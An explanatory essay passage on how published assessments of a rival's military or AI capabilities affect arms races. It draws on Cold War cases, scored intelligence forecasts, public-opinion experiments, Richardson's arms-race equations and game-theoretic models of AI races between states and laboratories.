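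Team B's report was secret, but its conclusions leaked to the press, where they appeared in what the Senate committee called "garbled and one-sided form". The committee did not name a source for the leaks. In 1978 Moynihan wrote that Team B's view of Soviet aims had gone "from heresy to respectability". The leaks do not fully explain this shift, because Soviet deployments and the wider campaign against arms control had also changed opinion.

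### *Soviet Military Power*

In September 1981 the Reagan administration's Pentagon published *Soviet Military Power*, a glossy 99-page booklet with paintings, maps and charts. It is the closest Cold War parallel to today's China report, whose sponsors copied the idea in 1999.

The DIA, which produced it, gives two accounts of its origin. *This Week in DIA History* (2019) says it grew out of classified briefings that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger gave to NATO ministers in May 1981. *Exposing the Truth* traces it to a request the previous year from the Senate Armed Services Committee, particularly from Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat. Both accounts may be true, but they suggest different motives.

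Officials told The New York Times that they wanted the Pentagon's booklet on Soviet armed strength to dispel doubts, especially in the United States and Western Europe, about the administration's claim that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority. Gwertzman (1981), in *Pentagon Plans to Publish Study Describing Soviet Armed Strength*, reported in the same newspaper that most of the basic facts were already public. The new material included maps of Soviet missile launchers. To show the size of a tank factory in the Urals, the booklet's designers laid its outline over a map of Washington, where it stretched from the Lincoln Memorial to Capitol Hill.

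The booklet's figures could mislead even if they were accurate. It reported that the Soviet Union had spent 12 to 14 percent of its national output on its armed forces over 25 years, compared with about 7 percent for the United States. But the American economy was at least twice as large, so the two countries had spent roughly the same amount. The booklet also left out most American and allied forces. In 1980 a senior Pentagon official had told Congress that the United States led in 15 of 20 basic military technologies and trailed in none. Defence analysts complained at the time about the lack of comparison, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon's new book of Soviet military might*.

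The Pentagon printed 36,000 copies of the booklet's first edition, according to The Bulwark. The Defense Intelligence Agency had expected to produce only one edition, but in December 1982 Weinberger promised the Senate Armed Services Committee an update that the agency's staff had not known about. By 1991 the booklet had gone through ten editions and appeared in at least eight languages, including Russian. Printing peaked at nearly 400,000 copies in 1987.

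The booklet's effect on the budget is harder to find. Giselle Donnelly, who drafted the later law on China, says it did much to rally Americans behind Reagan's build-up. But Reagan had sent Congress his enlarged defence request in March 1981, six months before the first edition. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion poll, the share of people who thought defence spending was too low fell from more than half in 1980 to about a quarter in 1983. Adjusted for inflation, Congress's defence funding peaked in fiscal year 1985 and was already falling when the booklet reached its largest print run. The booklet may have slowed the loss of support or helped particular weapons through Congress, but it did not produce the build-up and could not keep it going.

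### The Soviet reply

The Soviet government responded in January 1982 with its own 78-page booklet, *Whence the Threat to Peace*, which had the same glossy style and was distributed in several languages. The Press' *Rejoinder to Pentagon* (1982) described maps that showed the Soviet Union almost besieged by American bases, ships and aircraft. The Soviet writers claimed that NATO and the Warsaw Pact were roughly equal and that the Reagan administration was seeking superiority. They also argued that Western Europe did not need the new American medium-range missiles due to arrive in 1983, because the American nuclear umbrella already protected it. A State Department spokesman called the booklet a "slick repackaging job". Time's *Battle of the Booklets* called many of its claims false but praised the improvement in Soviet propaganda.

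The reply proves that Soviet officials read the American booklet and cared about its effect on Europeans, but not that they built anything because of it. By July 1981, before the first edition, they had deployed some 250 SS-20s, the mobile missiles that NATO feared most. When the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov announced new missile deployments in November 1983, he gave the arrival of American missiles in Europe as the reason. Garthoff's spending history also suggests that the booklet did not prompt a buildup, because Soviet leaders kept military spending on its slower course until about 1985, through the first four years of the series.

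No known Soviet weapons decision can be traced to *Soviet Military Power*. The documented Soviet response was to issue a publication of their own. Soviet leaders learned nothing new about their own forces from the booklet, and they could learn about Reagan's plans from his budget. Internal Soviet papers might still show that it had some influence.

### The cybernetics scare

Computing is a closer parallel to AI than missiles are, because analysts feared what the technology might become. In the early 1960s some CIA analysts, led by John Ford, began to worry about Soviet cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. The Communist Party had endorsed cybernetics in its 1961 programme, and Soviet scientists were proposing to manage the whole economy by computer. Slava Gerovitch, a historian of Soviet science, has described how the analysts' warning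 reached the White House. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, wrote that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would bring "a tremendous advantage". He thought self-teaching computers might be running entire Soviet industries by 1970.

Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician in Kyiv, did design a national network to link computing centres across the country and guide economic planning. But ministries did not want to give up control of their information, and the finance ministry opposed the cost. In 1970 the Soviet leadership declined to build the full network and let ministries and factories develop separate systems, many of them incompatible. By then the government had also decided to copy IBM's computers instead of relying on Soviet designs. The analysts had reported the scientists' aims correctly but badly overestimated how much of the work Soviet institutions would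 allow.

The American response cost little. Kennedy's science adviser set up a panel to study the problem, and Ford helped found the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964. Gerovitch also links the scare to the origins of the Arpanet, the Pentagon-funded computer network that preceded the internet. The timing fits, since the Pentagon's research agency hired J. C. R. Licklider, who promoted linking computers, in October 1962. But the agency had taken on research into computers for military command the year before, so it had other reasons to hire him. The later influence in the opposite direction is clearer. News of the Arpanet helped Glushkov revive his proposal around 1970, though it was not enough to get his network built.

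### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers. The machines were to run many logical deductions at once, so that they could reason from stored knowledge, understand ordinary language and translate it. Japan was an American ally and the project was civilian, but Japanese car and chip makers were taking markets from American companies. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing, and urged a national response.

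In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published its plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative. The agency asked for about $600 million over five years to develop machine intelligence, with three military demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who wrote the standard history of the programme, describe Japan's project as useful in winning support from Congress but do not treat it as the programme's main origin. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had his own reasons for wanting a large expansion of research, and the agency's director, Robert Cooper, wanted military applications that Congress would pay for.

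The Japanese researchers built working parallel computers and programming languages for them, and trained many young engineers. They did not produce machines that could converse or reason broadly, and their special hardware had almost no commercial market, partly because ordinary computers had improved quickly. By 1992 the project had cost about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million. The ministry then offered the project's software free to anyone.

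DARPA spent about $1 billion over the decade, more than twice what Japan spent on the programme DARPA had cited as a threat. Japan did not enlarge its project in response. DARPA's vehicle could follow a road slowly under favourable conditions, but the agency ended that project in the late 1980s, and the pilot's assistant never entered service. The money also supported advances in speech recognition, chip design and parallel computing, and the naval project produced planning software that the Pacific Fleet's staff used. These results may have justified much of the spending even though the Japanese threat did not materialise.

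## How accurate intelligence forecasts are, and how people react to them

The bomber gap and the missile gap are a poor guide to how often intelligence forecasts are right, since historians chose to study them because analysts got them so wrong. To measure accuracy, researchers have to collect every forecast an office made over some period and check each one against what happened.

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared forecasts from part of the Canadian government with what happened. Canada's defence research agency funded the study. The forecasts came from reports that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. In the internal versions, the analysts gave each forecast a number out of ten, so 9 meant a 90 percent chance. Two outside experts then established what had happened. As a test, both checked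 the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90 percent. Mandel and Barnes removed forecasts with unclear outcomes and a few others, then scored the remaining 1,514.

In 94 percent of these forecasts, the analysts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50 percent. But that figure doesn't show whether a forecast of 60 percent should have been 90. Researchers check this by measuring calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the share of events that happen. Suppose an analyst gives 20 events a 75 percent chance each. If 15 happen, the analyst is well calibrated. If only 11 happen, the analyst was overconfident, and if 18 happen, underconfident.

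A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in telling which events to expect, for example by giving every event a 40 percent chance because 40 percent of such events happen. Researchers therefore also use the Brier score, which rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. They count an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0, subtract the outcome from the probability, square the difference and average the squares across all the forecasts. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The analyst who said 75 percent and saw 18 of 20 events happen scores (18 × 0.0625 + 2 × 0.5625)/20, or about 0.11. Saying 90 percent would have scored 0.09.

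The Canadian analysts' score of 0.074 was very good, and their main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that raising every 75 percent forecast to 90 and every 90 to 100, and lowering the low probabilities by the same amounts, would have cut the typical gap between forecast and outcome from about 13 percentage points to under 5. The analysts were most cautious on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical readers.

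The average forecast probability was within one percentage point of the share of events that happened. Forecasters could still have tended to warn too often, because some forecasts were that something would happen and others that it would not, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

About a sixth of the unconditional forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number. When Mandel and Barnes counted these as 50 percent, the Brier score rose only to 0.097. In a follow-up, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them, translating words such as "likely" into numbers. These forecasts were again well calibrated but underconfident. The analysts did as well on their reports' key judgements, according to *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, so easy topics did not seem to explain the result.

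Few other agencies' forecasts can be compared with Canada's for accuracy. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, write that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy and so do not know how good their forecasts are.

### Forecasts that take ten years to check

The Canadian forecasts covered periods of up to about a year, and the news usually showed what had happened. ODNI's statement that China aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030 is about a more distant date, and people may still disagree in 2030 about which country leads. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a proper test of forecasts ten or more years ahead would take at least ten years. Open Philanthropy also found that old forecasts are often worded too vaguely to score, which makes them a poor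 substitute.

There are also too few long-range forecasts about rivals' AI to judge how well calibrated they are. If an agency makes five and gives each an 80 percent chance, but such events happen only 60 percent of the time, it still has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least four right and looking well calibrated.

Publishing a forecast can also make its accuracy harder to judge, because governments may act on it. If American officials warn that China will catch up, and the government tightens chip controls in response, China may fail to catch up because of the warning. A scorer would then mark the forecast wrong even though it had been useful. The Canadian analysts wrote for officials, not the public, and a forecast about a Middle Eastern election was unlikely to decide a Canadian weapons budget. Forecasts about Chinese AI can affect budgets, chip exports and a president's diplomacy,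 so the analysts who write them face more political pressure.

The closest comparison that has been scored for accuracy is probably American forecasts of which countries would seek nuclear weapons. Miller (2021) scored 199 judgements from seven national estimates between 1957 and 1966, most of them looking ten years ahead, and found that nearly 80 percent were correct, though accuracy improved suddenly within that period. The table, based on the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, gives the share of judgements that proved true at each of the three highest commonly used levels of certainty.

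| Probability the judgement implied | True, 1957–58 | True, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35% of 17 | 76% of 33 |
| 95% | 80% of 5 | 82% of 11 |
| 100% | 43% of 14 | 94% of 31 |

In the 1950s most errors were false alarms. Analysts wrongly expected several American allies, including West Germany and Japan, to seek nuclear weapons. Miller concludes that forecasts later improved because analysts learned from these early failures. Spy satellites do not explain the improvement, because they concentrated on other countries' nuclear programmes. Miller also found no clear sign that analysts raised more false alarms about adversaries than about other countries, which counts against the idea that hostility alone inflates estimates.

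Like the 51 forecasts that Wohlstetter scored, the 199 judgements were not independent, since 20 were about West Germany and 20 about Japan. Miller also had to leave out 54 others that were too vague to score. Historians can usually establish whether a country sought a nuclear bomb, but there is no comparable test for whether a country is "leading in AI". Still, the worst forecasts were the earliest ones, made before analysts had seen how their predictions turned out, and analysts of Chinese AI have had few chances to learn in this way.

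### The people who read the forecasts

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested officials' own judgement. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 countries at four military colleges in North America and Europe. Each person read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true, giving 63,130 judgements in total. One statement was that NATO members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

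The officials were far too sure of themselves. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance, it was true 57 percent of the time, and when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most would have done better by answering 50 percent to every question. Most questions were about existing facts, but the overconfidence was worse on the smaller set of forecasts.

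Friedman also found that officials tended to believe whatever statement he presented. Some officials estimated the chance that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, while others estimated the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to 100 percent at most. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110, so answers were about five points too high on average. Friedman thinks this may contribute to threat inflation. If he is right, asking officials whether China will lead in AI by 2030 will tend to make a Chinese lead seem more likely to them than asking whether the United States will still be ahead.

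The tasks were very different, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the Canadian ones. Friedman's officials answered someone else's questions, quickly and alone. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own subjects, consulted colleagues and had managers review the text. Friedman suggests that such procedures may correct, or even overcorrect, people's natural overconfidence. An official assessment goes through much the same process as a Canadian report, while a busy legislator reading it is more like someone taking Friedman's survey. Some of the exaggeration could therefore come from readers, even when the assessment itself is cautious.

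Brief training made officials' forecasts more accurate. Friedman had some officials spend about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, an improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation. But *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that telling analysts to beware of overconfidence, without first checking which way they err, may only make their assessments vaguer. That advice would be wrong for analysts like the Canadian ones.

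### Words and numbers

In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of success". The general responsible for the wording meant that the odds were poor, but Kennedy thought they were good.

Trained readers also disagree about what intelligence forecasts mean. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner had five experienced analysts read American intelligence reports and estimate the probability that each report implied for certain events. On 22 of the 83 questions that more than one analyst answered, their estimates differed by at least 50 percentage points, partly because many questions were more specific than the reports. Stastny and Lehner used these estimates to score the reports' accuracy, and concluded that a prediction market, in which intelligence staff bet points on events, was more accurate. Mandel (2019) disputed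 this in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, pointing out that the analysts' estimates of what the reports meant closely followed their own opinions. The reports' low scores may therefore have reflected those opinions rather than the reports themselves.

An official scale that ties words to percentages, like the American one, should reduce such confusion, but only if readers understand the words as the scale defines them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from evidence of how people use the words. Readers understood these scales better than those used by American and British intelligence. Confidence ratings are even harder to interpret, because analysts and policymakers struggle to define "confidence", according to Friedman and Zeckhauser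 (2017) in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*.

Many analysts avoid expressing probabilities as numbers for fear that this will make a guess look scientific and encourage rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this in survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. The fear had some basis when participants made the estimates themselves, because using numbers increased overconfidence, especially among the least accurate.

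This is an argument for putting numbers in published assessments of Chinese AI, but numbers would not necessarily slow a race. Many officials would regard building faster as safe and holding back as risky. If so, numbers might make them less willing to hold back.

### Telling people that a rival is building

Americans support military AI more when they think that other countries are developing it. In a 2018 poll cited in *Adopting AI* (2023), 30 percent supported developing AI for warfare, but 45 percent did if adversaries were developing similar weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a similar increase, from 39 to 53 percent, in a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in spring 2025. The share who strongly supported such weapons roughly doubled, to 25 percent. Both polls asked about a hypothetical rival, and neither result shows that people would accept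 higher taxes to fund the weapons.

Experiments give firmer evidence of cause because they randomly assign what people are told. *AI on the Battlefield?* surveyed 2,500 Americans and found that people who learned that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons became more supportive of them. The researchers attribute this to concern about security, but allies' weapons are not an obvious threat, so part of the effect may come from learning that such weapons are becoming normal. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, had earlier found that support rose when he presented autonomous weapons as more necessary (*Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, Duck of Minerva, 2016).

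The experiment closest to the American debate about China found much less. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short messages or none. One, quoting a White House security official, urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China, and it barely changed opinions. Another, quoting Elon Musk, warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, and it reduced agreement with more military AI investment by 27 percent. The third gave much the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about common humanity, and it had little effect, so the 27 percent drop may be partly due to Musk being the source, or to chance.

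The experiment also could not measure the effect that matters most here, that of hearing about an arms race at all. Everyone, including those who read no message, was first told that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" and that both countries were investing billions. The results therefore show only what a further message adds.

GovAI also found that Americans rated China's AI research slightly above their own. 52 percent called China's above average or the best in the world, and 46 percent said the same of America's. The researchers believed the two countries led the field, and they called for studies of how opinions would change if people were given accurate information about each country's abilities.

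Alarm about a rival seems to have less effect on support for safety limits. *AI on the Battlefield?* found that competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to restrict military AI. GovAI found almost no correlation between wanting more military AI and wanting to cooperate with China, so many people evidently want both. Change Research made voters choose in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), and most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), 22 percent thought it not too important or not at all important for the United States to be the world leader in AI.

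Nobody seems to have tested a real official assessment in this way. A researcher could show one group ODNI's sentence about 2030, a second group the same sentence with CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap, and a third group neither. Comparing the groups' support for military spending, faster development and safety rules would show how publishing the assessment affects opinion. The existing studies suggest that news of a rival's weapons can raise public support for building similar ones. They don't show how long the effect lasts, whether the size of the rival's lead matters, or whether legislators react as the public does.

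Evidence from wargames is even thinner. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports an experiment with 42 volunteers from an online forum's chat group. About half imagined being president when China achieved an AI breakthrough, and all 42 then estimated the chances of cooperation between the two countries. Imagining the scenario may have raised the estimates, but the group was tiny, and the volunteers were predicting cooperation rather than choosing a policy. Friedman thinks wargames could help to test officials' judgement, but says it would be hard to vary one feature while keeping the rest of the game the same.

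*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* also tested a version of the question, by reminding randomly chosen Chinese internet users of the AI competition with the United States or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. These users became more willing to share personal data with private companies, which could help Chinese firms train AI. But the study did not measure support for military spending, and internet users' views do not determine the PLA's budget.

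## Models of arms racing, and tests of them on spending data

In an arms race, two governments react to each other, and scholars have two opposite accounts of how such reactions go wrong. The American political scientist Robert Jervis compared them in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. Each buys weapons for protection, but the other takes them as proof of hostility and buys more, so both become more alarmed. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand. It takes its rival's weakness or concessions as permission to go further, and attacks because it wrongly expects little resistance.

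According to a teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, governments in both the spiral model and the deterrence model choose a harmful policy because they wrongly expect it to make the other side comply. In the spiral model they threaten a state that is already frightened, while in the deterrence model they appease a state that sees no reason to stop. Threats often work where concessions make things worse, and vice versa, according to the handout.

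The two models therefore have opposite implications for publishing an assessment. If China mainly seeks safety, an alarming American report leads to American weapons and threats that frighten it, and a more useful report would describe China's weaknesses and fears as well as its strengths. If China wants to expand, the alarming report alerts voters and allies in time and shows Beijing that it cannot prepare unnoticed. Choosing between the two requires knowing China's intentions, which counting chips or testing AI models does not reveal.

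It is unclear from history whether overestimating or underestimating a rival's hostility is more dangerous. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, wrote that states have gone to war after making each mistake. Scholars usually treat the First World War as the example of a spiral and the Second as the example of failed deterrence. But before 1914 two British officials, Eyre Crowe and Thomas Sanderson, disagreed about what Germany wanted, and Jervis thought that historians still could not be sure the British government had acted on the right view. He also observed that governments surprised by a rival's unwelcome behaviour tend to blame its motives rather than its situation. An American analyst could make this mistake about Chinese chip factories, which might be part of a bid for dominance or a way to cope with American export controls.

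Accurate information also stops only some spirals. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* gives misperception as one cause and the security dilemma as another. Better assessments could end a spiral that began with a mistake about the other side. They would do less where each government correctly sees that the other is afraid but still feels unsafe without more weapons.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, turned this kind of reaction into equations between the world wars. With a term added for misperception, they are:

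dx/dt = k·b·y − a·x + g

dy/dt = k·b·x − a·y + g

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficient k measures how strongly a country reacts to its rival's arms, and a measures how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back. The constant g stands for grievances and ambitions that would make a country arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The added term, b, is the perception factor, which is 1 for a country that sees its rival's arms accurately and 1.2 for one that overestimates them by 20 percent. It can differ between the two countries.

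Arms stop growing when each country's reaction and grievance balance its burden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a = 1, k = 0.8 and g = 1. If each country sees the other's arms accurately, then x = 0.8y + 1 and y = 0.8x + 1, and both settle at 5. The table shows how misperception changes the final levels, both for these countries and for countries that react half as strongly.

| Perception | Final levels, k = 0.8 | Final levels, k = 0.4 |
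|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 5 and 5 | 1.7 and 1.7 |
| One overestimates by 20% | 8.4 and 7.8 | 1.8 and 1.7 |
| Both overestimate by 20% | 25 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.9 |
| Both overestimate by 30% | No stable level | 2.1 and 2.1 |
| Both underestimate by 20% | 2.8 and 2.8 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

When only one country is mistaken, the other still increases its arms from 5 to 7.8, because it correctly sees that its rival now has more weapons. When both overestimate by 30 percent, each unit of arms on one side produces 1.04 units on the other (0.8 × 1.3), which is more than the burden can offset, so arms grow without limit. One country could cause this unlimited growth alone by overestimating its rival by a little over 56 percent.

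These results are dramatic mainly because k is close to a. With k at 0.4, the same 30 percent error on both sides raises arms by only a quarter. Critics who say that exaggerated reports cause runaway arms races are therefore assuming that governments both misjudge their rivals and react strongly to them.

The equations also assume that neither country ever corrects its error. If the time unit is a year, two countries that start at 5 and overestimate each other by 20 percent take more than 17 years to get halfway to 25. After four years, roughly as long as the missile gap lasted, they would have reached about 8. Richardson also assumed that more arms on one side always produce more on the other, that budgets have no ceiling, and that no country gives up because it is too far behind. Poast (2021) recounts in *To understand international politics, you need to "think about thinking"* that Richardson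 himself said the equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think".

A published assessment can change two terms in the model. It can raise b at home if it exaggerates, or move b towards 1 if it corrects a mistake. Correcting an underestimate raises arms, from 2.8 to 5 in the example, so an accurate report does not always slow a race. The assessment can also offend the rival and raise its g. If one country's g rose from 1 to 1.5 while both countries saw each other accurately, arms would rise from 5 each to about 6.4 for the offended country and 6.1 for the other. In this example, a lasting offence raises arms less than a 20 percent overestimate by one side.

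### Races that reward finishing first

In Richardson's model, countries build up weapons they already know how to make. Countries racing to invent something may also cut corners on safety to finish sooner, and learning more about a rival can lead a country to cut either more corners or fewer.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and the team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster that hurts everyone. A losing team's payoff depends on enmity, which runs from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad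 for it as a disaster.

The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. When µ is higher, differences in capability matter more and teams gain less by skimping on safety.

| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
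| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the danger. This is true in comparison with teams that know nothing, not even their own capability, but no government that publishes an assessment is in that position. The last two columns give the useful comparison. Between them, learning about the rival makes a disaster more likely when µ is 2, but less likely when µ is 1 and enmity is moderate.

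The reason is that a team that finds itself far ahead can give up part of its lead to improve safety and still win. If the teams find that they are close, the one behind can hope to overtake by taking fewer safety precautions, so the leader has to take fewer too. Where capability and safety alone decide the winner, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 11 percent, and a lead of 0.45 gives 50 percent.

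*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck to this model. The state that performs better probably wins, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how probable that is. A state that is half a unit ahead wins 62 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 95 percent when it is 6. In the paper's main illustration, publicly known capabilities make the race safer than private ones when decisiveness is below 6, and more dangerous when it is above 6.

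So the effect of publishing CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 lags by eight months would depend on how much an eight-month lead is worth. If Chinese developers could not realistically overtake, American ones could be more cautious. If both governments thought that a small final push would decide everything, the same estimate could make both hurry. The effect would also depend on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) concluded that a laggard holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, related work by the same researchers found that a larger gap raises the risk between bitter enemies and lowers it between milder ones.

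The atomic bomb shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can start a programme. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. The bomb's development also shows decisiveness rising. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and they greatly increased spending on it.

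The same authors' example of the ICBM race is weaker. They argue that the United States built up a force of more than 1,000 missiles largely because it believed the Soviet Union was ahead, but that belief had collapsed well before officials settled on the final number.

### Newer models, and why some favour openness

Several models from 2025 and 2026 let the players stop or slow down, which changes the value of information. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

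The two firms do better at the safe pace than in a race only if the yearly risk of disaster exceeds the extra profit growth from racing. For example, if profits would grow by 20 percent a year in a race and by 8 percent at the safe pace, the risk has to be above about 12 percent a year. Both firms race when the risk is low, but racing by both is not a stable outcome when the risk is high. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

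Hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that can conceal its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour openness about what companies have built internally. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. When disaster is likely enough, the firms in its model want to stop only if their rivals stop. If they cannot see clearly whether a rival has stopped, each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

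This conflicts less with Armstrong and colleagues than it seems to, because the two models allow different responses. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond afterwards, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to choose a lower one. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to cheating, and information helps them detect it. An official assessment could have either effect. A statement that China is close behind gives the United States a reason to hurry, but if the two countries had agreed to slow down, regular and credible assessments would help each check that the other was complying.

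Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, applied similar reasoning to two states deciding whether to race to superintelligence or pause. A state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They found four possible outcomes:

- Both states pause, because a catastrophe would cost more than winning could bring.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when the two are almost level.
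- Either outcome can hold, because each state would pause if it trusted the other to do so.
- The leader pauses while the laggard races, hoping to overtake.

The fourth outcome shows that reassuring news may not slow everyone. A leader that learns it is well ahead may pause, and the laggard may then see a chance to get ahead. The paper also finds that uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, so an official report that made superintelligence look achievable could encourage racing even if it left out who was ahead. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence for now. The 15 percent figure is the paper's own choice, based on surveys of AI researchers.

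*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that is ahead of a competitor and finds proof that its own model is dangerous. The laboratory can warn the people who would have to defend against the model. The warning gives the competitor a reason to be careful, but it also suggests that the laboratory has made progress. If that suggestion is strong enough, the competitor sometimes speeds up even though it believes the warning. The laboratories with the most to lose therefore stay silent more often. Adding a confidential channel can make the competitor less likely to respond to each public warning.

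Ding's case differs from an American report about China, because Chinese developers already know what they have built. Such a report tells them only how much Washington knows and how worried it is. Ding's case is more like the part of an assessment that describes American strengths. If American officials write that the United States is ahead and explain why AI matters in war, Beijing might act on that information.

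None of these models measures what real governments do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate, and notes that a real race may include companies and smaller states. Laboratory experiments are beginning to test some of the predictions. One of them, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), reports the effect in its title, which fits the idea that a laggard cuts corners. However, players in an experiment have no armies, voters or budgets to manage.

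### What American and Soviet budgets show

Richardson tested his equations on the defence budgets of two alliances before the First World War, France with Russia and Germany with Austria-Hungary. Their combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The annual increases were £5.6 million, £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million, and they lie close to a straight line when plotted against total spending, as his theory predicts. But there are only four data points, and the combined figures don't show whether either alliance was reacting to the other.

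Researchers have decades of annual military spending figures from the Cold War. They typically test whether last year's Soviet spending helps to predict this year's American spending after controlling for last year's American spending, then run the same test for the Soviet Union. If it does, the result is consistent with a country reacting to its rival, but if the country's own previous budget predicts its spending just as well alone, inertia is the simpler explanation.

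Inertia is a strong rival to arms racing as an explanation for military spending. Ships and missiles take years to build, soldiers need paying every month, and officials usually begin with the previous year's budget and argue about changes to it. In *Military Spending in the United States, Soviet Union, and the People's Republic of China*, Thomas Cusack and Michael Don Ward (1981) compared an arms-race model with explanations based on domestic politics and economics, and found more support for the domestic explanations.

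Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett (1992) did find a reaction when they studied American military spending from 1965 to 1990 in *Public Opinion and the Common Defense*. American public opinion affected spending, but changes in Soviet spending, or in the gap between the two countries' spending, had more influence. This supports the claim that a rival's build-up can raise spending at home, partly through voters. The study does not separate the effect of the Soviet build-up from the effect of the reports that Americans read about it.

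Researchers have no agreed count of how often such tests show a reaction, because the results depend on the years, spending measure and equation used. Paul Dunne and Ron Smith reviewed this work in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (2007) and found the clearest evidence of Richardson's pattern between India and Pakistan, and much less stable results for other rivals.

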